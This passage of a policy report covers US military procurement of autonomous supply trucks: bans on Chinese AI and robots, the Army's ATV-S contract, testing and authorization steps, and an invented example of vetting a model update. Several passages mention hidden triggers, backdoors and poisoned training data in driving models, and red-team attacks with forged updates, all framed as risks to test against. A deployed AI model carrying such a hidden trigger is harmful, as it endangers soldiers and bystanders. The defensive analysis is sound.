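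An FCC waiver lets robots already on the market keep receiving certain software updates until at least 1 January 2029. If the waiver ends then, the restriction on updates could leave these robots with known flaws unpatched.

On 28 October 2026 Trump also signed a proclamation declaring that imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. It started trade negotiations, and officials must report on them by about 26 April 2027. According to Mintz, it has not yet imposed any new tariffs or quotas.

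### Bills that were not yet law in December 2026

The next defence act could add a ban on military use of Chinese robots, but it was still a bill in early December 2026. The House version is H.R. 8800 and the Senate version is S. 4784, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

The House bill met opposition for reasons unrelated to robots. On 30 June the House rejected the rule for debating it by 224 votes to 198, according to the House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 8800* (2026). The House passed the bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran, according to Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version a week earlier for the same reason. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense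 Authorization* (2026) still compared the House bill with one that only a Senate committee had passed.

By early December, negotiators expected to release the final text of the defence act within days, and both chambers would then have to pass it. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that party leaders had agreed to attach three bills restricting China's access to advanced chips and chip-making equipment. She adds that Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century. Some version will therefore probably become law, but its AI provisions remain uncertain.

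The House-passed bill would ban the military from using Chinese robots, according to *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (Chen, 2026). Its effect on cargo vehicles would depend on how the final text defines a robot. A law written for humanoids and robot dogs might not cover a tracked carrier with the same cameras and software. Negotiators could also drop the ban, as they may drop the right-to-repair reforms discussed earlier.

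House drafters also proposed measures on reporting AI incidents and on putting new models into service quickly, but neither is law. An early subcommittee draft is a poor guide to what might pass, because the full committee later approved its own text and the House and Senate could each change it again.

Both proposals would overlap with existing law. Section 1513 already requires a framework that includes "incident reporting procedures," so a new reporting law would matter most if it set a deadline or gave Congress the reports. Section 1533 already tasks a team with enabling "rapid development or procurement" while it writes the rules for assessing models. An order to deploy new models faster could leave less time for those assessments.

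### Are bans by origin worth having?

The measures don't share one definition of a foreign product.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What makes a product foreign |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 AI ban | Law, in force | DeepSeek, High Flyer or a related company developed the AI |
| Section 164 LiDAR ban | Law, in force | The maker has ties to one of four countries |
| Ban on contracts with companies on the 1260H list | Law, in force for direct contracts | The company is on the department's list |
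| Commerce connected-vehicle rule | Regulation, with the software ban starting in model year 2027 | China or Russia has ownership, control or jurisdiction over the supplier |
| FCC robot restrictions | In force for new models | The factory is outside the United States |
| House ban on military use of Chinese robots | Bill, not law | To be settled in the final text |

The main argument for such bans is that inspection can't rule out a well-hidden backdoor from a supplier that a rival government can secretly compel. A ban also works quickly. Section 1532 required removals within 30 days, while the assessments under section 1533 may take until 2028. Lawmakers also worry about long-term dependence. According to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026), a bipartisan group argued that Beijing was repeating the strategy that won it the global drone market, and that it could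 use connected robots for espionage and sabotage.

A truck maker that has to replace a Chinese LiDAR may also have to retrain its perception model and repeat the test drives, because the new sensor will produce a different pattern of points. Replacing a base model is even harder, because everything built on it may have to change. NVIDIA, an American company, started the smallest of its new models from its own weights, but a small army supplier may not have the money or data to do the same. Mintz also warns that the October proclamation covers parts and components, so future tariffs could make robots built in the United States more expensive.

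The bans are uneven in ways that have little to do with risk. Section 1532 bans DeepSeek by name but not Alibaba, whose weights are known to be in American driving models. The Commerce rule covers family cars but not the heaviest vehicles on the road. The FCC restricts new robots from allied countries as well as China. Some of these choices have practical reasons, such as the more complicated supply chains for heavy trucks, but an adversary could look for gaps in the rules.

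Bans can also give false assurance. A supplier could truthfully declare that its truck contains no DeepSeek model and no Chinese LiDAR, but the truck could still be insecure because of poisoned public data, a dishonest employee or careless workmanship. Sections 1512, 1513 and 1533 are meant to address these risks, but the department has much more work to do on those sections than on a ban.

Enforcing a ban also requires knowing what a product contains. An inspector can open a truck and read the maker's name on a LiDAR, or compare the unit with one from a known factory. It is much harder to establish which earlier models an AI model was built from, and the requirement to document how developers built their models may not be ready until June 2027, more than 16 months after the DeepSeek ban took effect. The case for banning by origin is therefore stronger for sensors than for models. Congress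 could make the model ban more useful by stating whether it covers fine-tuned weights and by requiring suppliers to list every model they started from.

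## How do defence buyers test and contract for autonomous vehicles?

Roadside bombings in Iraq and Afghanistan helped push the US Army to develop self-driving supply trucks, according to Breaking Defense. The Army's current programme, the Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S), buys a kit of sensors, computers and driving software that fits on heavy trucks the Army already uses. The Army first made prototype agreements with three firms and now plans a ten-year production contract with one. An earlier programme, begun in 2017, gave soldiers 60 driverless trucks, but the Army ended it without producing any more.

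### What the leader-follower trials found

In September 2020, the Army began a year-long demonstration with the 41st Transportation Company at Fort Polk, Louisiana, and fitted robotic kits to all 60 of the company's trucks. Two soldiers in a lead truck could control four driverless trucks, by day or night and on or off roads, according to *The Future is now at JRTC* (Johnson, Rothblatt and Overton, 2021). Five trucks would normally need ten soldiers, two per truck, so the kits reduced the number needed by eight. The Army hoped to have nine driverless trucks following each lead truck by the 2030s.

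Johnson and colleagues wrote that the trucks had driven on every surface "as if every truck had a full crew operating it". Johnson commanded the company and Overton was responsible for developing the Army's requirements for the technology, so neither was an independent judge. Their article gives no distances, failures or counts of how often a soldier had to intervene. Military Times' *Robot truck convoys* (2021) reports that the kit could not work with hydraulic brakes or a hydraulic throttle.

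The trials also showed that updating the vehicles' software takes longer than it sounds. In the U.S. Army article *Leader–Follower vehicles to offer Army increased operational capability*, Alfred Grein, then acting head of the Army's vehicle research centre, said of future improvements, "All we have to do is update the software." The article also reported that the next upgrade was still in safety testing at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland.

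In 2021 the Army planned to equip six truck companies with autonomy kits made by Robotic Research. Two years later it closed the programme and paid to return the trucks to ordinary use. Breaking Defense reported that Robotic Research had received $53.1 million for the last 60 months of work. The Army had decided to buy commercial technology instead of helping to develop its own, and did not blame a technical failure. Without published failure rates, nobody outside the Army can tell whether the replacement drives better than the old system.

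### From three firms to one

The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, ran the new competition. It asked for proposals by mid-June 2023, and the Army announced agreements with Robotic Research, Neya Systems and Carnegie Robotics that December. The agreements totaled $14.8 million for four prototypes from each firm, or about $1.2 million per prototype, according to Higgins (2023) in *Prototyping agreements awarded for Autonomous Tactical Vehicle System*.

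In the first of the programme's three phases, all three firms would demonstrate their prototypes. In the second, up to two would go on to formal Army testing with two more trucks each. In the third, the winner would build another 35, for a total of 41, to equip a first unit. U.S. Army slides presented in February 2024 describe the second phase as a performance test followed by an "operational demonstration". One soldier would lead four driverless trucks, the same ratio as at Fort Polk.

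The Army chose Carnegie Robotics and Forterra, formerly Robotic Research, for the second phase. It did not announce the choice, which became public only when officials mentioned it at a conference in February 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Carnegie, Forterra for autonomous logistics truck prototyping*. Major General Michelle Donahue, who led the Army's sustainment centre, expected the trucks to let divisional truck companies move 50 percent more supplies. The Army does not appear to have published results from either test phase that could be used to check her forecast.

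In 2026 the Army picked Carnegie Robotics as the winner. Federal Compass' *Army Award* lists the firm's prototype agreement as worth up to $16.9 million, with $9.8 million committed so far and an end date of 11 December 2026.

The fielding date has moved several times. The target in the 2024 slides was fiscal 2026, which ended in September 2026. In February 2025, Donahue estimated 12 to 18 months, or up to 24 if Congress did not pass a budget. Shortly before choosing the winner, the Army planned to field the first prototypes in early fiscal 2028, according to Defense Daily's *Army To Pick Autonomy Provider For PLS Trucks This Summer*. After the choice, Defense Daily reported a new target of mid-fiscal 2027, or around spring 2027.

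### What the production notice reveals

The Army first published notice W912CH26R0022 on 18 May 2026 and said it intended to award one contract, according to GovernmentContracts' *Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S)* (2026). In the 3 June version, copied in SamSearch's *Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S)* (2026), the Army named Carnegie Robotics and said it was not seeking competing proposals. The company had until 12 June to submit its proposal. The notice requests a proposal and does not show that the Army has signed a contract.

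The published description lists three functions: moving in a convoy, remote control by a soldier, and driving along preset waypoints. It does not mention cybersecurity, data rights, software updates, testing or the number of trucks. Bidders must log in to a government procurement portal for the full technical requirements, according to Govly's *Army Solicitation for Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S)* (2026). G2Xchange's *Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S)* (2026) lists a separate PDF of the request, added on 3 June. Readers therefore can't tell from the public description whether the Army asked for a list of base models, the right to retrain the software or a say over each update.

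Earlier documents are only slightly more specific. The 2023 competition asked for open architecture standards, so that the Army could add hardware and software from other companies, and Higgins lists "safe, reliable, and cyber-secure operation" among the desired characteristics. A separate Defense Innovation Unit request for driverless road vehicles asks bidders to increase the average distance driven between human takeovers, which testers can measure, but on security it asks only for "robust cybersecurity measures", which almost any bidder could claim to have.

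The contract's length makes its terms on updates especially important. If Carnegie Robotics released a new version every 90 days, the Army would receive about 40 versions over ten years, and an acceptance test at the start would cover only the first. The Army would also have less power to negotiate testing and data rights after signing the contract.

An "indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity" contract commits the buyer to a small minimum order and lets it order more when it wants. The Army could therefore sign the contract, wait for the first unit's experience in 2027 and order few trucks if the results were poor.

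### How other transaction agreements work

The ATV-S prototype agreements are other transaction agreements, a flexible type of contract. The federal law that allows them for prototypes, section 4022 of title 10, normally requires that at least one significant participant be a non-traditional firm, meaning one that does little traditional defence work, or that all the main participants be small or non-traditional firms. Otherwise, private parties usually have to pay at least a third of the cost.

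These agreements are faster mainly because the parties can negotiate terms instead of accepting a long list of standard clauses. A software firm may not need to set up a special accounting system for one military project. The ATV-S competition took about six months from the proposal deadline to the announcement of the agreements.

The larger saving comes after the prototype stage, when the department can award a production contract to the same firm without another competition, provided it chose the participants competitively and the prototype succeeded. The Army cited this authority in its notice to Carnegie Robotics. Other robot projects could follow the same route. For example, American Rheinmetall's contract for four vehicles under Project Sustainment includes possible follow-on orders, according to Truck News' *American Rheinmetall taps Harbinger platform for Army autonomous logistics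 vehicles*.

The Army can also fund prototypes through a consortium, a group of companies with which it has a standing agreement. Its contracting office in Detroit signed such an agreement with the National Advanced Mobility Consortium in September 2023. HigherGov describes a plan to use this agreement for a commercial ground robot, with prototypes for a "limited operational assessment".

Some protections that buyers expect in an ordinary defence contract are missing unless someone writes them in.

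| Subject | Ordinary defence contract | Prototype agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's computer network | A standard clause requires the supplier to protect sensitive defence information and report intrusions within 72 hours | The duty applies only if the agreement includes it |
| Rights in data and software | Standard clauses set them, largely according to who paid for the development | The parties negotiate them |
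| Evidence for the price | The supplier may have to certify its costs | The supplier usually doesn't have to |
| Challenges by losing bidders | The Government Accountability Office can review the award | The office generally reviews only whether the department was entitled to use this kind of agreement |

Flexible terms could also give the buyer a stronger agreement than the standard one. Standard data clauses predate learned models and do not clearly cover weights or training clips, while a prototype agreement could require the supplier to hand over both. But the buyer's negotiators have to know what to ask for, and a small vehicle office may have nobody who has ever inspected a model.

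The planned ATV-S production contract should restore many of the standard protections. In its notice, the Army describes the contract as "non-commercial" and based on the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main procurement rulebook. But if Carnegie Robotics paid for its driving software itself, the Army may get only limited rights to change or share it. The government has been rewriting its procurement rules since 2025, so the exact clauses will depend on the contract's date.

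### The checks between a trial and a unit

An army truck must pass several checks before a unit can use it regularly. The order varies, and programmes often repeat some checks.

Before soldiers take part in a test, the Army's test command reviews the known hazards and issues a safety release, which may include conditions such as a top speed or a minimum distance from people. Engineers then measure performance on a test range, where they can repeat the same stop or turn hundreds of times.

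Cyber testing usually has two stages. Specialists first get access to documents, accounts and equipment and work with the programme office to find as many weaknesses as possible. They might discover, for example, that a maintenance port accepts an old password. A red team then acts as an enemy while soldiers carry out a mission with the vehicle. This second stage might show whether an intruder could use that port to stop a convoy and how long the soldiers would take to notice.

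Operational testing uses ordinary soldiers instead of the supplier's engineers, in conditions as close as possible to a real mission. A truck might stay in its lane on the range but stop so often on a rutted track that its crew goes back to driving it by hand. The U.S. Army says the infantry resupply project described earlier will have such a test in early 2027, when a unit will try the competing robots and report back before the Army decides on production. Breaking Defense reported that each vendor will supply four prototypes, which is enough to compare how easily soldiers can use them but too few to learn much about rare failures.

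ATV-S uses a fast route called middle-tier acquisition, which is meant to produce a prototype that soldiers can use within five years. The programme was approved in October 2023, so its deadline would be about October 2028. An operational demonstration on this route can be less demanding than the full operational test that the law requires before large-scale production of a major weapon.

The vehicle's computers also need an authorization to operate, in which a senior official accepts the remaining cyber risk. The official considers evidence on things like user accounts, encryption, known flaws and plans for fixing them. In September 2025 the department announced a new process with more automation and continuous monitoring. Authorization does not certify that the truck drives well. A model with a hidden trigger could run on a properly encrypted computer with every known flaw fixed, so the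 official needs separate evidence about the model.

Materiel release is the Army's decision, made before equipment enters general use, that the equipment is safe and works as required, and that units will have the training, manuals and spare parts to support it. Roaten reports in *Budget delays to impact US Army Autonomous Transport Vehicle system fielding* that Donahue mentioned this step when she warned that a late budget would delay ATV-S.

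A later software update can undermine any of these decisions. Slides in the U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026), from the office responsible for the trucks, propose a system to continuously deliver software updates "at tactical edge", meaning to units near the front. This system could get a security fix to a convoy within hours. It could also deliver a retrained driving model that no soldier has tested, unless the Army sets different rules for security fixes and driving models. The slides list cyber and electronic warfare as challenges but do not describe how much testing an update would need.

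### A smaller Pentagon test office

The Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the armed services' operational tests. It approves test plans for programmes on its oversight list and reports to Congress on whether equipment works. Congress created it in 1983 because lawmakers doubted that the services would always be frank about their own weapons.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. According to his memo, an internal review had found that some of the office's work was redundant and not required by law, and the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

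The office's budget is also falling. The Department of War's *FY2027 r1*, a set of budget tables, shows $336 million for operational test and evaluation in fiscal 2026 and a request for $112 million in 2027, a cut of two-thirds. The tables include no explanation for the change, and some of the work could move to other accounts. Congress can also approve a different amount.

The cuts may not affect ATV-S directly, because the Army's own test command runs trials of Army trucks and the Pentagon office concentrates on larger programmes. The Army's testers are separate from the office that buys the trucks, but they still belong to the service that wants the trucks. With fewer people outside the Army to question a test plan, a mistake in it is more likely to go unnoticed. The loss of these outside reviewers may matter most for learned models, which few testers have experience with.

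### Does the autonomous weapons directive apply?

Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover unarmed cargo trucks. The January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It expressly excludes unarmed platforms.

The directive's requirements depend on how the vehicle uses force, regardless of how well it drives itself. A truck that carries missiles as cargo is still unarmed. If the Army fits it with a machine gun that fires only at targets a soldier has selected, the truck becomes part of a semi-autonomous weapon and the directive applies. If the gun can choose targets and fire by itself, senior Pentagon officials normally have to review the system before formal development and again before fielding. The exclusion for unarmed platforms doesn't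 cover ROGUE-Fires, the Marines' uncrewed missile launcher, because it is a weapon as well as a self-driving vehicle.

Driverless cargo trucks can kill people, but the directive excludes them from some useful testing rules because they are not weapons. It requires weapons to undergo realistic tests against an adversary who adapts. After changes to the system, it also requires regression testing, which repeats old tests to check that the new version still passes them. Other Army rules or a cargo truck's contract may require similar tests. The Army could copy the directive's requirements into the ATV-S contract without treating the truck as a weapon.

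### Accepting one model update: an illustration

This example is invented. An army company has 60 driverless trucks running version 4.1 of a supplier's driving model. The model sometimes mistakes thick dust for a wall and stops. The supplier offers version 4.2, trained on another 40,000 clips of dusty conditions.

Before testing, the army asks for a signed list of the base models, datasets and tools behind version 4.2, with a hash for each file. The list must identify every change since version 4.1 and the firms that filmed and labelled the new clips. The army also asks for the training logs and the supplier's own test results, including failures. After any conversion for the onboard chip, army engineers check that the file on the test truck is the one the supplier signed. They would refuse to start testing if a record were missing or a hash did not match.

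| Test | Invented result for version 4.2 | Ground for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of 20,000 recorded scenes that the supplier has never seen | Corrects 140 old errors but makes 35 new ones | Any new failure to detect a person within stopping distance |
| 600 drives through dust with each version | Needless stops fall from 18 to 6 | More needless stops than with the old version |
| 200 deliberately unsafe commands sent to the separate controller | The controller blocks all of them | Any unsafe command gets through |
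| Red team attack with jamming, false signs and forged update files | The truck slows down but stays within its limits | The team gains control or installs a file |
| Return to version 4.1 without a radio link | Takes eight minutes | Takes more than ten minutes or fails |

Version 4.2 is better on average, with 105 fewer errors in the replay, and chance alone would rarely produce such a large drop in needless stops. But in nine of its 35 new errors, it misses a person lying in the road whom version 4.1 had detected. Those nine are 3 percent of the 300 recorded scenes that show someone lying down. Training on the supplier's dusty clips may have made the model miss low, indistinct shapes.

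The army refuses the update because its contract makes any such failure grounds for refusal. Without that rule, an officer under pressure to reduce stops could use the better average to justify accepting the update. The radar might detect some of the people the model missed, but the army can't count on that.

The result depended heavily on the choice of test scenes. If only 20 scenes had shown someone lying down, a model that missed 3 percent of such people would have had about a 54 percent chance (0.97²⁰) of passing without a miss. The army therefore needs many test scenes of serious situations that are rare in ordinary driving.

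The army tells the supplier what kind of mistake it found but keeps the nine images secret. If the supplier had them, it could train the model to pass those scenes without fixing the wider problem. When the supplier returns with version 4.3, the army repeats the entire replay, because retraining can change the model's behaviour anywhere. It also repeats the dust drives, the red team attack and the rollback test. It does not need to repeat every check of the braking hardware, which hasn't changed.

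Version 4.3 passes, and the army installs it on six trucks. If each makes five runs a day, they complete 300 runs in ten days. The other 54 trucks get the new version only if no truck fails to detect a person or has an unexplained loss of control during those runs.

Every truck keeps version 4.1 in its spare storage area until the whole company has used the new version successfully. The army also keeps its own signed copy in case the supplier withdraws that version or goes out of business. A soldier can restore version 4.1 at the truck without asking the supplier. Security fixes for the radio come in a separate file, so restoring the old driving model does not bring back an old radio flaw.

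Refusing version 4.2 would mean more needless stops until the repair is ready. If the second round of tests delays the repair by three weeks and all 60 trucks make five dusty runs a day, they would make 6,300 runs in that time. At the rates in the table, they would stop needlessly about 126 more times than with version 4.2. Soldiers can put up with that on a training area, but some of those stops could be fatal under artillery fire, and a commander might reasonably accept version 4.2 for a route with no people on it. The contract should allow this exception, name the officer who can approve it and set an end date.

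### British rules and Ukrainian purchasing

Britain's policy is broader than the American weapons directive. The Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It covers AI throughout defence, so it applies even to an unarmed driverless supply truck. Defence organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for AI, assess the risks of each system and manage them throughout its life.

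A named senior officer should make it harder for a vehicle office, a cyber team and a supplier to each assume that another has checked the model. But JSP 936 is an internal policy, so a supplier has to follow its requirements only where the contract includes them. It also doesn't set a maximum failure rate or a minimum test mileage for a truck, so a British buyer would still have to write something like the table of tests above.

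Ukraine gives frontline units much more choice over what they buy. Units can order drones and ground robots through Brave1 Market, a government-backed online marketplace, partly with points they earn for missions. Manufacturers need only a simplified approval before supplying the forces. Units then report faults directly to the manufacturer, which can change the next batch. This system lets Ukraine order more than 22,000 ground robots in less than eight months, while the US Army is still preparing to give one company its first ATV-S trucks.

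Testing at the front usually exposes weak wheels, batteries and radio links quickly, but it can easily miss a hidden trigger in a learned driving model, because the trigger may never appear before the enemy uses it. Ukraine can accept this risk more easily because most of its robots are inexpensive, slow and remotely operated, and many have no learned driving model. Buyers need much stronger evidence before the first mission of a heavy truck that drives itself at highway speed among civilians.

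An army can buy small batches of remotely driven robots quickly and save the slower checks for shared driving models, update systems and vehicles that could kill bystanders. It should raise its standards as the fleet grows, because a shared fault does far more harm in several thousand trucks than in ten.

Testing also accounts for less of the American delay than the comparison with Ukraine suggests. The Army spent six years on its previous leader-follower programme before dropping it, and in 2025 officials said the lack of a budget threatened the ATV-S schedule. In the illustration above, a second full round of testing took three weeks. Steady funding and fewer changes of programme would probably save the Army more time than weaker tests would.
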